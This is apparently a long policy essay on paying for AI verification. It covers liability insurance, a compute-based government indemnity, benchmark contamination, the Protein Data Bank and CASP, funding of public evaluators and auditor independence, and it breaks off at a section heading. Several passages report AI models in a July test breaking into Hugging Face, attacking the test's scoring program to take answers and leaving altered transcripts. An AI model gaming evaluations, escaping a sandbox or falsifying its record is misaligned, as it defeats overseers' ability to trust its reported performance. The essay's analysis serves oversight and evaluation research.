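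Compulsory insurance depends on insurers being willing to sell the required cover. A required limit of $100 billion would effectively ban the activity because nobody would sell that much cover, while a limit of $50 million would leave the largest risks almost unchanged. Even specialist policies may omit the losses that matter most, since the AIUC report advises insurers to exclude, at least for now, failures of the companies that supply the underlying models.

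Catastrophe bonds could raise money from investors, who receive interest but lose their investment if a specified disaster happens. The trigger for a hurricane bond might be wind speed. Leung and colleagues know of no accepted trigger for AI; the length of a model's outage, for example, may bear little relation to the harm it causes. They expect a government scheme to come last, after a large loss has made the problem hard to ignore.

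### Compulsory government indemnity

In his 2024 paper, Trout proposed that the government act before such a loss by requiring every developer training a model above a set size to buy indemnity from it. The developer would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. Size would be measured in "effective compute", the number of arithmetic operations adjusted for how efficiently the developer's methods use them. This would avoid the loophole in the Future of Life Institute's threshold, which counts operations alone.

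A government agency would estimate the harm from each type of disaster, and experts would estimate its probability. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion and the experts put its chance at 1 in 10,000, the fee for that risk would be $100 million. A developer that convinced the experts it had halved the chance would save $50 million. The fee is due before training, so it could deter a developer even from risking a disaster that would leave nobody to sue or compensate. Trout acknowledges that for such risks the indemnity is really a tax.

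Each year the agency would survey independent experts and the developers themselves. It would typically ask how likely a particular disaster is within a given period, for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Since the agency can't wait for a disaster to check the answers, it would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

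Each expert gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each possible answer. In Prelec's formula, an expert who chooses answer k scores

ln(x_k/ȳ_k) + α Σ x_j ln(y_j/x_j)

Here x_k is the share of experts who chose k, ȳ_k is the geometric mean of the group's predictions of that share, and y_j is her own prediction for answer j. The first term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions, with a weight of α.

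Suppose the experts predict on average that 25 per cent will call a risk "high" and 75 per cent "low", but 40 per cent choose "high". The first term is then ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, for those who said "high" and ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22, for those who said "low".

This rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. An expert who has seen worrying evidence expects some colleagues to have seen it too, so she expects "high" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. Her honest answer therefore has the best expected score, provided she believes most of the others are also answering honestly.

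Developers have a strong reason to lie. If the agency pays $10,000 for each point, a score of 0.47 earns $4,700, which is trivial beside a $50 million reduction in the fee. Trout suggests raising the payments dramatically or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. He also wants independent experts to make up the vast majority of respondents, and he proposes heavy fines for collusion, rewards for whistleblowers, and a ban on private polls of experts just before the survey.

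Even when a developer's answers about itself are ignored, the developer can still raise its competitors' fees by exaggerating their risks. Trout counts on this rivalry to stop developers from agreeing to understate risks, but it doesn't give them a reason to be honest. The scheme therefore depends on the independent experts, who may be hard to find because many specialists in the field have worked for or received money from developers.

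Honest experts can also be wrong, and the scoring method does not remove their disagreements. If half of them put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster at 1 in 100 and half at 1 in 1 million, the agency would set a fee of about $5 billion if it used the ordinary average, but $100 million if it used the geometric mean. Trout accepts that the scoring method needs more testing.

If the fee is too low, the public subsidises the developer. Charging for a risk of 1 in 1 million when the true risk is 1 in 10,000 would bring in $1 million instead of $100 million. Politicians would have reason to tolerate a low fee, because the public might never notice it, while the industry would immediately notice a high one. The agency would also decide which disasters to consider, what costs to assign them and which experts to use, and developers could lobby over each of these choices.

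Trout replies that the government already insures the industry without charge, because it could hardly refuse to help after a major disaster. A fee that is too low may therefore be better than none. He would also include an expiry date or shift more of the risk to developers over time, and return some of the revenue to the industry through matching funds for safety research.

The fee in the nuclear scheme did not encourage care. As Trout explains, the government charged for its indemnity at a fixed rate per unit of a plant's maximum power, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee. An AI fee based only on effective compute would have the same fault. To reward care, the agency would need to assess each developer's precautions, which would require access to information that developers prefer to keep private.

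Charging a fee for each training run also misses risks that arise after training. By the July test, OpenAI had already trained the models that broke into Hugging Face. A fee set before training would have given the company further reason to secure the test only if the experts had foreseen the test or the company had expected an incident to raise its next fee.

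## Are ground truth and evaluation tools public goods?

Insurers and courts need reliable tests and good records of agents' failures, which Catalini and colleagues want governments to fund as public goods. But a company can restrict access to a failure log or charge for a test, so not everything on their list is a public good. Public funding for the other items needs a different justification.

### Public goods, club goods and natural monopolies

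Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep out people who do not pay. A public good is neither, while a private good, such as a sandwich, is both. A club good, such as a subscription database, is excludable but not rival, because readers need a password but one more reader does not leave less for the rest. A common resource, such as fish in the open sea, is rival, but it is hard to keep people from using it.

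Samuelson's condition gives the efficient supply of a public good. Everyone uses the same units, so their benefits add up. If MB_i(G) is what user i gains from one more unit when the supply is G, and MC(G) is the cost of that unit, the efficient supply satisfies

MB_1(G) + MB_2(G) + … + MB_n(G) = MC(G)

For a private good, each unit goes to one person, so that person's benefit alone should equal the cost.

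Suppose it costs $2 million to collect another thousand records of agents' failures, and the records would save each of ten deployers $300,000. The records are worth collecting because the total saving is $3 million. But no single deployer would spend $2 million to save $300,000. Collection should continue until another thousand records would save each deployer only $200,000.

A natural monopoly is a market that one supplier can serve at lower cost than two, as with water pipes. The term describes the cost of supply, so a natural monopoly can sell a private good or a club good. Catalini and colleagues think libraries of rare failures and registries of outcomes have strong natural-monopoly characteristics.

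Deployers that pool their records are more likely to see rare failures. If a failure happens once in 10,000 runs, a deployer that makes 1,000 runs a year has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it within the year. Ten such deployers that pool their records have a 63 per cent chance. Ten separate libraries would cost more than a shared one, and each would contain less.

Catalini and colleagues fear that companies will turn this data into a "proprietary moat", which is possible only if the data is excludable. Their account therefore implies that failure records become a public good only when somebody publishes them.

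### Sorting the list

Catalini and colleagues' proposals cover at least seven different things.

| Item | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner exclude people? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failure records** | No | Yes, until someone publishes them | Club good; public good once published |
| **Registries of real outcomes** | No | Yes | Club good, probably a natural monopoly |
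| **Test sets** | Yes, if models train on them | Only while the tasks are secret | Common resource if published; closer to a club good if secret |
| **Test software** | No | Yes, unless it is open source | Club good or public good |
| **Audit formats** | No, and each new user makes them more useful | Yes, but this defeats their purpose | Public good in practice |
| **Interpretability tools** | No | Hardly, once the methods are published | Public good, but of little use without access to the model |
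| **Expert auditors' time** | Yes | Yes | Private good |

A registry of outcomes records what happened after an agent did its work, such as whether patients saw a doctor on time after the agent booked their appointments. Privacy law may require the registry to restrict access even if the government funds the registry.

Open-source test software comes close to a public good because anyone can copy it, but someone still has to maintain it. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025) warns against equating open source with a public good, and argues that open AI needs public institutions to sustain and distribute it.

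Running the software also takes computing power, which is a private good. *GardenBench* (2026) cites an estimate that the cost of testing the most advanced models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year. Running nine benchmarks once on nine models cost $40,000. Testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, cost $26,000 even at the model's most efficient setting. A small deployer may therefore be unable to afford to run a test, even if the software is free to download.

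Interpretability tools help people understand how a model arrives at its output. Catalini and colleagues call interpretability "essential public infrastructure" and want governments to fund open-source tools. Anyone can read a published method, but applying it usually requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has unless the weights are public. Without a right of access, publicly funded tools would mostly help people study open-weight models.

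An auditor who spends an hour on one company's agent cannot spend that hour on another's. Catalini and colleagues expect the best experts to work for a few companies rich enough to insure agents' results, leaving everyone else with "best-effort automation". That would be a problem of scarcity and market power, and calling expertise a public good would not increase the supply of experts.

Experts can produce public goods, such as tests that anyone may use. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund evaluation as they fund measurement standards, and that public institutes should recruit and pay leading professionals, because market pay may undervalue this work's benefit to society.

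### Why full liability does not pay for a shared library

Catalini and colleagues derive a condition for how much deployers will spend on verification that also helps others. Each deployer chooses an amount of effort, v, at a cost κ(v). (This κ is unrelated to the multiplier for shared blind spots.) The deployers' combined effort, V, produces tools and knowledge that let everyone verify more work. The internalised share is ϑ. Each deployer then increases its effort until

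κ′(v) = ϑ(1 − τ)L_a · ∂s_v/∂V

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is the harm it prevents across the economy, multiplied by ϑ. A planner who cared about everyone would set ϑ = 1, so the economists conclude that verification is under-supplied whenever liability is imperfect.

That seems to imply that perfect liability would solve the problem, but it would not. L_a is the work done by all deployers' agents, so a deployer in this equation bears a share of everyone's harm. Liability law makes a company pay for the harm its own agents cause. If there are n equal deployers, each one's agents cause 1/n of the harm, and the condition becomes

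κ′(v) = (ϑ/n)(1 − τ)L_a · ∂s_v/∂V

With ten deployers and full liability, each counts only a tenth of the benefit of its effort on shared tools. The economists' model has infinitely many tiny deployers, so each would count none of the benefit and contribute nothing, no matter how strict the law. To make each of the ten count the full benefit, courts would have to charge it ten times the harm it caused, which would also make it check its own work too much and deploy too little. Full liability still leads a company to spend the right amount on checks that protect only its own work.

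Suppose a library of failures costs $30 million to build and, under full liability, would reduce expected damages by $10 million for each of ten deployers. The library is worth $100 million in total, but a deployer that built it alone would lose $20 million, so nobody builds it.

If one company had 40 per cent of the market and so 40 per cent of the benefit, it would save $40 million and build the library for its own use. If it expected to pay for only half the harm it caused, it would save only $20 million and would not build it. A company builds the library alone only if its share of the benefit, multiplied by the share of harm it expects to pay for, exceeds 30 per cent. Liability therefore makes the library valuable to deployers but does not ensure that any of them will pay for it.

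This is a reason to place some liability on developers regardless of who was careless. A developer saves the same $40 million if its model runs the agents of four of the ten deployers and it is liable for their failures. An insurer that covers those four deployers is in a similar position. Since three companies supply the models for most business deployments, developers may be the only companies with a large enough stake to build such a library on their own. However, the developer could keep the library to itself, and the other six deployers would then miss out on $60 million in possible savings.

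The ten deployers could also agree to pay $3 million each, and each would save $10 million. If they plan to publish the library, each would prefer to let the other nine pay. If only members can use it, all ten have reason to join, because a club can solve the free-rider problem by excluding those who don't pay.

But suppose 50 start-ups would each save $200,000 by using the library. A $3 million fee would shut them all out, so $10 million of harm would go unprevented, even though letting them in would cost the club almost nothing. A lower fee for small companies would recover some of this loss. The argument for publishing the library is therefore that exclusion is wasteful, even though it is possible.

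Weil favours making liability the centre of AI policy but accepts that it cannot solve public-good problems by itself. He is referring to alignment and safety research, which he suggests supporting through prizes, other public subsidies and philanthropy. He considers such research non-excludable because it is hard to use an idea without revealing it. That reasoning fits a new training method better than a failure log, which a company can consult for years without showing it to anyone. With failure logs, owners never sharing them is a bigger problem than outsiders taking them for free.

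### Tests that wear out

A test set is the hardest item to classify. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that people use to compare models. Once its tasks are online, companies that collect web pages as training data are likely to collect the tasks and answers too. A model trained on them may get a high score from memory, a problem known as contamination. This can happen without anyone cheating, and each model that trains on the tasks makes the benchmark less useful to everyone else.

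Contamination has been common for years. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites an audit that found over 16 per cent of MMLU, a popular set of exam questions, to be significantly contaminated for Meta's Llama 2. It cites another that found contamination of up to 91.8 per cent on popular multilingual benchmarks.

The best recent example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task came from a real problem in one of 12 open-source projects and was reviewed by three software engineers. A model had to repair the software so that it passed tests the model could not see. AI developers widely used the benchmark to report progress.

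In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the text for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given little more than the task's ID.

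These results show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. More direct evidence came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One task required an option that the instructions did not mention, and the model's reasoning included details of that option from the software's later release notes.

The benchmark also had faults that lowered scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that an older model often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Many of the tests rejected correct repairs because they required a detail that the task had not specified. If no model could solve those 82 tasks without prior knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be about 84 per cent. The best models had already reached 80.9 per cent, so further gains would have been hard to interpret.

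OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Five engineers had reviewed each suspect task. The problem this time was mainly poor tests rather than contamination, but this case also shows that a published benchmark needs ongoing maintenance, which no single user has much reason to fund.

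OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it has an interest in which ones people trust. Its evidence is credible partly because it counts against OpenAI's own models as well as its rivals'.

### Hidden and renewed tests

The obvious way to keep a test's answers from models is for its owner to hide the tasks, run each model on them and publish only the scores. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that hiding the tasks closes only one of five routes by which answers can reach a model.

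| Route | What the model has seen | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | The task itself | Keep the task private |
| **Derivative** | The document the task came from | Check the sources, or combine several in one task |
| **Temporal** | The outcome it is supposed to predict | Ask about outcomes unknown when training ended |
| **Distributional** | Many tasks with the same pattern | Change or regenerate the tasks, and compare scores |
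| **Acquired** | The answer, during the test | Isolate the test and review what the model did |

A hospital might use published case reports to write a private test of medical diagnosis. A model trained on those reports could recall the diagnoses without having seen the test.

Writing new tasks helps with only some of these routes. A model may answer a new arithmetic problem without the reasoning the test is meant to measure, because the problem follows a familiar pattern. Changing the names and numbers, or adding an irrelevant sentence, can reveal this by lowering the model's score.

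An agent can also find answers while the test is running. In July, OpenAI first reported that its models had taken answers from Hugging Face's database, but an independent investigation described by Angulo and colleagues found that the attack targeted the program that scored the test. According to both accounts, the models obtained answers by another route during the same runs. The investigation also found altered transcripts, so reviewing a model's own record of its actions is not enough when the model may have broken out of the test.

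Few test results come with enough information to judge these risks. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders examine 41 documents, including research papers and reports from AI companies, and found none that addressed all five routes. The coders often disagreed about when a question applied, so the study's detailed percentages are less reliable than this basic finding.

Keeping a test set secret makes it excludable. Its owner can decide which models to test and charge developers for the service, so the hidden tasks resemble a club good. But once the owner publishes the scores, any deployer, insurer or court can use them without paying. A market can therefore fund hidden tests if developers will pay for the scores, but a developer has little reason to buy a score that makes its model look bad.

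Hiding the tasks also slows their decline but does not stop it. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) uses a set of questions that its creator kept off the public web until publication, and warns that an unseen benchmark can become partly contaminated within months. Even restricted tests can leak into training data indirectly, for example when one model is trained on another's output. If the tester accesses a model through its developer's online service, the tasks also pass through the developer's computers.

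Repeated use can make a hidden test less reliable even if none of its tasks leak. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and a developer submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 80 per cent on such tasks. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of about 1.8 percentage points. If the scores vary independently, the highest of the 20 will be about 83.3 per cent on average. The developer can report the highest score even though no version is better than the others. The test's owner can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or publishing every score, and both are easier when the owner controls access.

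The main disadvantage of secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in the test. OpenAI found the flaws in both programming benchmarks by reading the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should normally publish these details. The paper's repository, OpenEval, contains more than 10 million model responses to over 160,000 test items. Researchers can use it to identify poor questions and check whether a benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

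A tester can combine secrecy and openness by hiding each set of tasks while it is in use, then publishing it and replacing it with a new one. The public good is then the steady supply of new tests and published scores, rather than any one set of tasks. Supplying new tests is expensive if people have to write every task. OpenAI describes its own use of privately written tasks and trained human graders as resource-intensive.

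### The Protein Data Bank and CASP

For decades, structural biology has combined an open archive with temporarily hidden tests. Proteins are chains of small molecules, and the shapes they fold into help determine what they do. The Protein Data Bank, founded in 1971, is a free archive of protein shapes that scientists have measured in laboratories.

Berman and Burley (2025), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, give detailed costs for the archive's US centre in 2023.

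| Task | US spending in 2023 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking and adding new structures | $2.8 million | $420 for each of 6,698 structures |
| Preserving the archive | $2.2 million | About $10 for each of 214,070 structures |
| Distributing the data | $2.5 million | About 30 cents for each of 8.2 million internet addresses |

The total of $7.5 million is tiny compared with the estimated $21 billion it would cost to replace the data. The archive's page *Impact* explains that this estimate assumes $100,000 per structure. It measures the cost of repeating the experiments, not the value of the results, and it does not come from a neutral source, since Burley leads the US centre's federal grants. Still, even a much lower estimate would far exceed $7.5 million. Other grants had already paid for most of the expensive laboratory work, so the archive could turn scattered results into a shared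 resource for $420 a structure.

At first, contributing was voluntary. By the 1980s, it was clear that valuable data would be lost without firmer rules, and a group of scientists petitioned to make deposit in the archive a condition of publication. An international committee issued guidelines in 1989. Most scientific journals eventually refused to publish a new structure unless it was in the archive, so scientists who wanted credit for a discovery had to share their data.

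CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, provides tests for methods that predict protein shapes. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded it in 1994, according to UC Davis Genome Center's *CASP and the Nobel Prize-Winning Breakthrough of AlphaFold*. Every two years, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they expect to release soon. The organisers give competitors each protein's chemical sequence, and the competitors predict its shape before the measured shape becomes public.

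Independent assessors, who may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, then compare the predictions with the experiments. In 2024, more than 100 research groups submitted over 120,000 predictions for more than 150 targets, according to CASP (2026). The organisers publish the predictions and the results, and the next round uses new structures.

CASP is also cheap. *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a grant record from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), lists $638,990 for the 2023 fiscal year. If that was typical, a two-year round cost about $1.3 million in federal money, or roughly $8,500 per target, excluding the cost of the experiments that produced the answers. The record lists the project's end date as May 2025, but CASP's website still names the NIH institute as a sponsor, and the 2026 contest went ahead.

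Both institutions contributed to AlphaFold, the protein-prediction system from Google DeepMind. Sosnick (2023) lists three features that made protein prediction attractive for AI: it was a huge search problem, the archive had over 100,000 structures for training, and success was easy to measure. AlphaFold's second version dominated CASP in 2020, and its accuracy was often comparable to lower-resolution experiments. Two of its creators shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. According to Berman and Burley, all three of that year's chemistry laureates acknowledged the archive's key role.

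CASP gave DeepMind a reliable way to find out whether its system worked. Moult told Scientific American that DeepMind chose a problem on which its researchers could "genuinely show themselves" whether they had succeeded (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*). AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue, and DeepMind has since dissolved the team. The AlphaFold database is still available and other groups have built their own versions of the system, so the public data and tests have outlasted the company's interest.

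Old CASP targets also show how tests become less useful once their answers are public. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* describes a recent benchmark on which general-purpose AI models beat the best automated methods of early CASP contests. Those early targets have been public for many years, and the new models appear to have trained on large amounts of biological data, so the comparison may partly reward memory of answers that the original contestants could not have looked up.

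### Where the analogy fails

Proteins have measurable shapes, so assessors can calculate a prediction's error by comparing it with experimental results. An agent's work often has no known correct answer to check against, especially when the question is whether it caused hidden harm. CASP has found that progress is slower when the target is less settled, as with proteins that take several shapes.

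The incentives to contribute differ even more. A biologist who deposits a structure gains a publication, while a company that reports its agent's failure may be sued and lose customers. Journals could enforce the deposit rule because scientists needed to publish in them, but a company does not need a journal's approval to deploy an agent.

The protein archive has had the same difficulty with commercial data. Berman and Burley estimate that drug companies hold at least 100,000 structures as trade secrets, about half as many as the public archive contains. They argue that companies would no longer harm their competitive position by releasing much of this data, yet the companies still keep it private. A voluntary archive of agents' failures would probably miss many of the most useful records for the same reason.

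Records of agents' failures also lose value faster. A protein structure measured in 1980 can still be useful, so spending $10 a year to preserve it is a bargain. A failure that depends on one version of a model may disappear when the developer replaces that version a few months later. General lessons last longer, such as the danger of letting an agent read untrusted web pages while it has access to private files. An archive of failures would therefore need people to extract those lessons as well as store the records.

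Publication can also help attackers. A detailed account of how hidden text misled a purchasing agent would help other deployers protect themselves, but criminals could copy the method before everyone had fixed the weakness. An archive might have to delay publication or give some details only to trusted users. It would then be partly a club good, even with public funding.

Finally, AlphaFold is evidence that public data can improve what AI does, but not that it helps people check what AI does. A public failure library would be valuable to developers for training better agents. But once they had trained on the recorded failures, those cases could no longer show how the agents would handle unfamiliar ones.

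CASP avoids this problem because laboratories keep producing new structures, each of which can serve as a test before it becomes training data. A registry of real outcomes could similarly supply new tests for agents whose work has a clear result. For example, its operators could ask an agent to predict which insurance claims an auditor will reject, withhold the auditor's decisions until the agent has answered, and then publish them. For harms that nobody routinely records, someone would still have to pay people to write the tests.

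## Who should produce and pay for verification

Someone has to produce the tests and failure records that help everyone, and whoever pays can influence what gets tested and what gets published. Evaluators also need access to the models, which funding alone does not guarantee.

### Who pays, who owns the results and who can refuse

| | Who pays | Who owns the results | Who can refuse access to a model |
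|---|---|---|---|
| **Government institute** | Taxpayers | The government, which can publish or withhold them | The developer, unless a law requires access |
| **Body funded by a levy** | Developers, through a compulsory charge | The body, unless the law says otherwise | The developer, unless a law requires access |
| **Grants and prizes** | Governments or charities | Usually the researcher, though the funder can insist on publication | The developer |
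| **Industry consortium** | Member companies | The members | Each member, for its own models |
| **Non-profit evaluator** | Donors | The evaluator, subject to any agreement with the developer | The developer |
| **Private auditor** | The audited company | Usually the company, under its contract | The company, which can also change auditors |

Open-weight models are an exception to the last column, because anyone can download and test them. For other models, a levy without a right of access would fund a body that could test only what developers allowed.

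A levy prevents companies from withdrawing funding after a bad result. IFP, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the main US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), needs $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it. That would be $14 million each if split equally among the six companies that signed the White House's AI accord in September 2026. A levy based on revenue or computing power would be easier on small developers than an equal split. The US drug regulator has charged companies for reviewing their medicines since 1992. The fees pay for more reviewers and faster decisions, but critics argue that they encourage the agency to treat drug companies as customers.

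Voluntary donations are a less secure way to fund verification. IFP supports a bill that would create a foundation through which companies and charities could help CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). IFP suggests using the foundation for fellowships and partnerships, while public money continues to pay for CAISI's core work. That division is sensible because a developer that helped fund the core work could threaten to withdraw support from the people testing its models.

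Funders can pay for verification work in advance through grants, or only for success through prizes. Prizes suit goals that the funder can state and check, such as tricking a purchasing agent into revealing a payroll file. They suit open-ended goals less well, such as showing that an agent does no hidden harm, because success is hard to judge. The British government's latest AI package includes a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cybersecurity companies, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Governments can also give researchers computing power. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a US House committee voted 29 to 0 for a permanent National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers and students shared computing power, data and tools.

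The main consortium of developers is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Members of a consortium can share tests and failures they would not publish, and they know their own models better than any outsider. But they can quietly avoid a test on which they would all do badly.

METR, a non-profit in California, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. It relies on donations and says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to their models. A developer that disliked METR's findings could end that access, though it could not cut METR's income.

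### Quadratic funding

Trout proposes using some of the fees from his indemnity scheme to match developers' own spending on safety research. The matching method, which he calls quadratic financing, comes from *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2019) by Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. If contributors give c_1, c_2 and so on up to c_n, the project receives

F = (√c_1 + √c_2 + … + √c_n)²

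Contributors pay their share and the public fund pays the rest. The table shows three ways for a project to raise $400,000 from developers.

| Contributions | Project receives | Public top-up |
|---|---|---|
| One developer gives $400,000 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Four developers give $100,000 each | $1.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Ten developers give $40,000 each | $4 million | $3.6 million |

A project backed by only one developer gets no public money, since it may benefit only that developer. Support from ten developers suggests that the benefits are widely shared.

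In theory, the formula also solves the free-rider problem. With four equal contributors, an extra dollar from one of them raises the project's funding by $4, so each keeps giving until another dollar of research is worth only 25 cents to it. That additional dollar of research is then worth $1 to the group, which equals its cost. In general, contributor i stops when its marginal benefit equals √c_i divided by the sum of the square roots of all contributions. These fractions add up to 1, so the result meets Samuelson's condition for the efficient supply of a public good.

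The earlier library of failures cost $30 million and was worth $10 million to each of ten deployers. Under the formula, each deployer would contribute only $300,000, and the public fund would pay the other $27 million. When n deployers contribute equally, the fund pays (n − 1)/n of the cost, so the method needs a large source of money, such as Trout's fees.

Quadratic funding counts only the benefits that contributors expect for themselves. If companies pay for just half the harm they cause, they will stop giving when another dollar of research still prevents $2 of harm. The method therefore depends on liability, or on a fee like Trout's, to make companies care about losses to strangers. Trout also argues that liability simplifies the problem because only developers have to coordinate, rather than countless potential victims.

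Cheating is the main practical risk. A developer that splits its $400,000 among four shell companies collects $1.2 million of public money. Developers can also agree to back each other's projects. With only a handful of large companies involved, officials could probably spot a false identity but might miss a private agreement. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing and defences against both kinds of cheating.

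He designed the programme for research that developers want because it lowers their fees. The programme would work less well for tests meant to expose developers' failures, since a test that every developer dislikes would attract no contributions and so no public money.

### Public evaluators in late 2026

| | Money | Staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US centre (CAISI)** | $10 million a year | No permanent director since July 2026 | Depends on developers' cooperation |
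| **UK AI Security Institute** | About $80 million a year, with another £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, by its own account | Depends on developers' cooperation |
| **EU AI Office** | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 in 2025, across all its work | Legal power to require it |

The $80 million is an inference from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British budget. The UK institute tests the most powerful models before release, and its extra £120 million is worth about $161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. IFP calculates that the American centre would get $850 million a year if the United States spent the same share of its government budget on it as Britain spends on its institute.

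The EU's AI Office can't devote all its staff to testing models, because they also write guidance and policy. But it has the strongest legal position. Since August 2026, the AI Act has let the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses.

The American centre hired a director in April and lost him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. According to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026), an official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

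It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics fear political interference with the centre's findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. In August the White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

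*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists a request to raise the centre's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, close to the $26 million that IFP considers the minimum for basic evaluations and standards. The House committee's bill would authorise $20 million a year until 2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

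IFP suggests that NIST could also move money from its laboratories to the centre. That looks harder now, since the same budget request would cut the laboratories' funding from $844 million to $729 million.

NIST has begun to supply tests itself. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models in selected areas on data nobody else has. This is a public version of the hidden tests that a private owner could sell. The House committee also approved a bill for a voluntary NIST programme to track flaws in AI systems, which would start a public record of failures.

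### The deadline for outside auditors

For now, the US government is relying mainly on auditors that AI companies hire themselves. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up their own safety teams and to bring in outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, carried by The Jerusalem Post, December 2026). By the same date, they will announce how they plan to introduce controls, including some to stop models from entering computer systems unexpectedly, as OpenAI's did in July. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then.

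Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the labs' pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the five commitments Stan lists requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or prevents it from choosing a lenient auditor.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can reward leniency. Suppose an auditor expects to earn $2 million from a client over the next few years. If it reports a serious fault, there is a 50 per cent chance that the client will replace it, so it expects to lose $1 million on average. If it stays silent, there is a 2 per cent chance that it will be exposed and pay a $10 million penalty, an expected loss of only $200,000.

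The best-known example is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Congress responded by creating a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but the companies still choose and pay those auditors.

Two changes would reverse the calculation in the example. If somebody else chose the auditor, reporting a fault would no longer put the $2 million at risk. If independent staff repeated a fifth of the checks, the chance of exposure might rise to 20 per cent and the expected cost of silence to $2 million.

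### The trial in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a test of changes like these on factories in Gujarat, India. The state requires many polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit, and the factories had always chosen and paid their own auditors.

The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator to pick about half of 473 factories at random for a new two-year audit system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

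Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust. According to the repeat measurements, the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were adjusting results to suit their clients.

The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the character of particular auditors.

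Pollution also fell at the factories under the new system, by about 0.21 standard deviations, and it fell most at the worst polluters. Those factories had reason to worry about honest reports, because Gujarat's regulator can order a factory to close.

The trial tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A companion experiment suggests that more checking is not enough by itself. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists found that doubling the rate of government inspections in Gujarat improved compliance only slightly. The extra inspections were assigned at random and found fewer extreme violators than the visits inspectors chose themselves.

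### From factories to AI models

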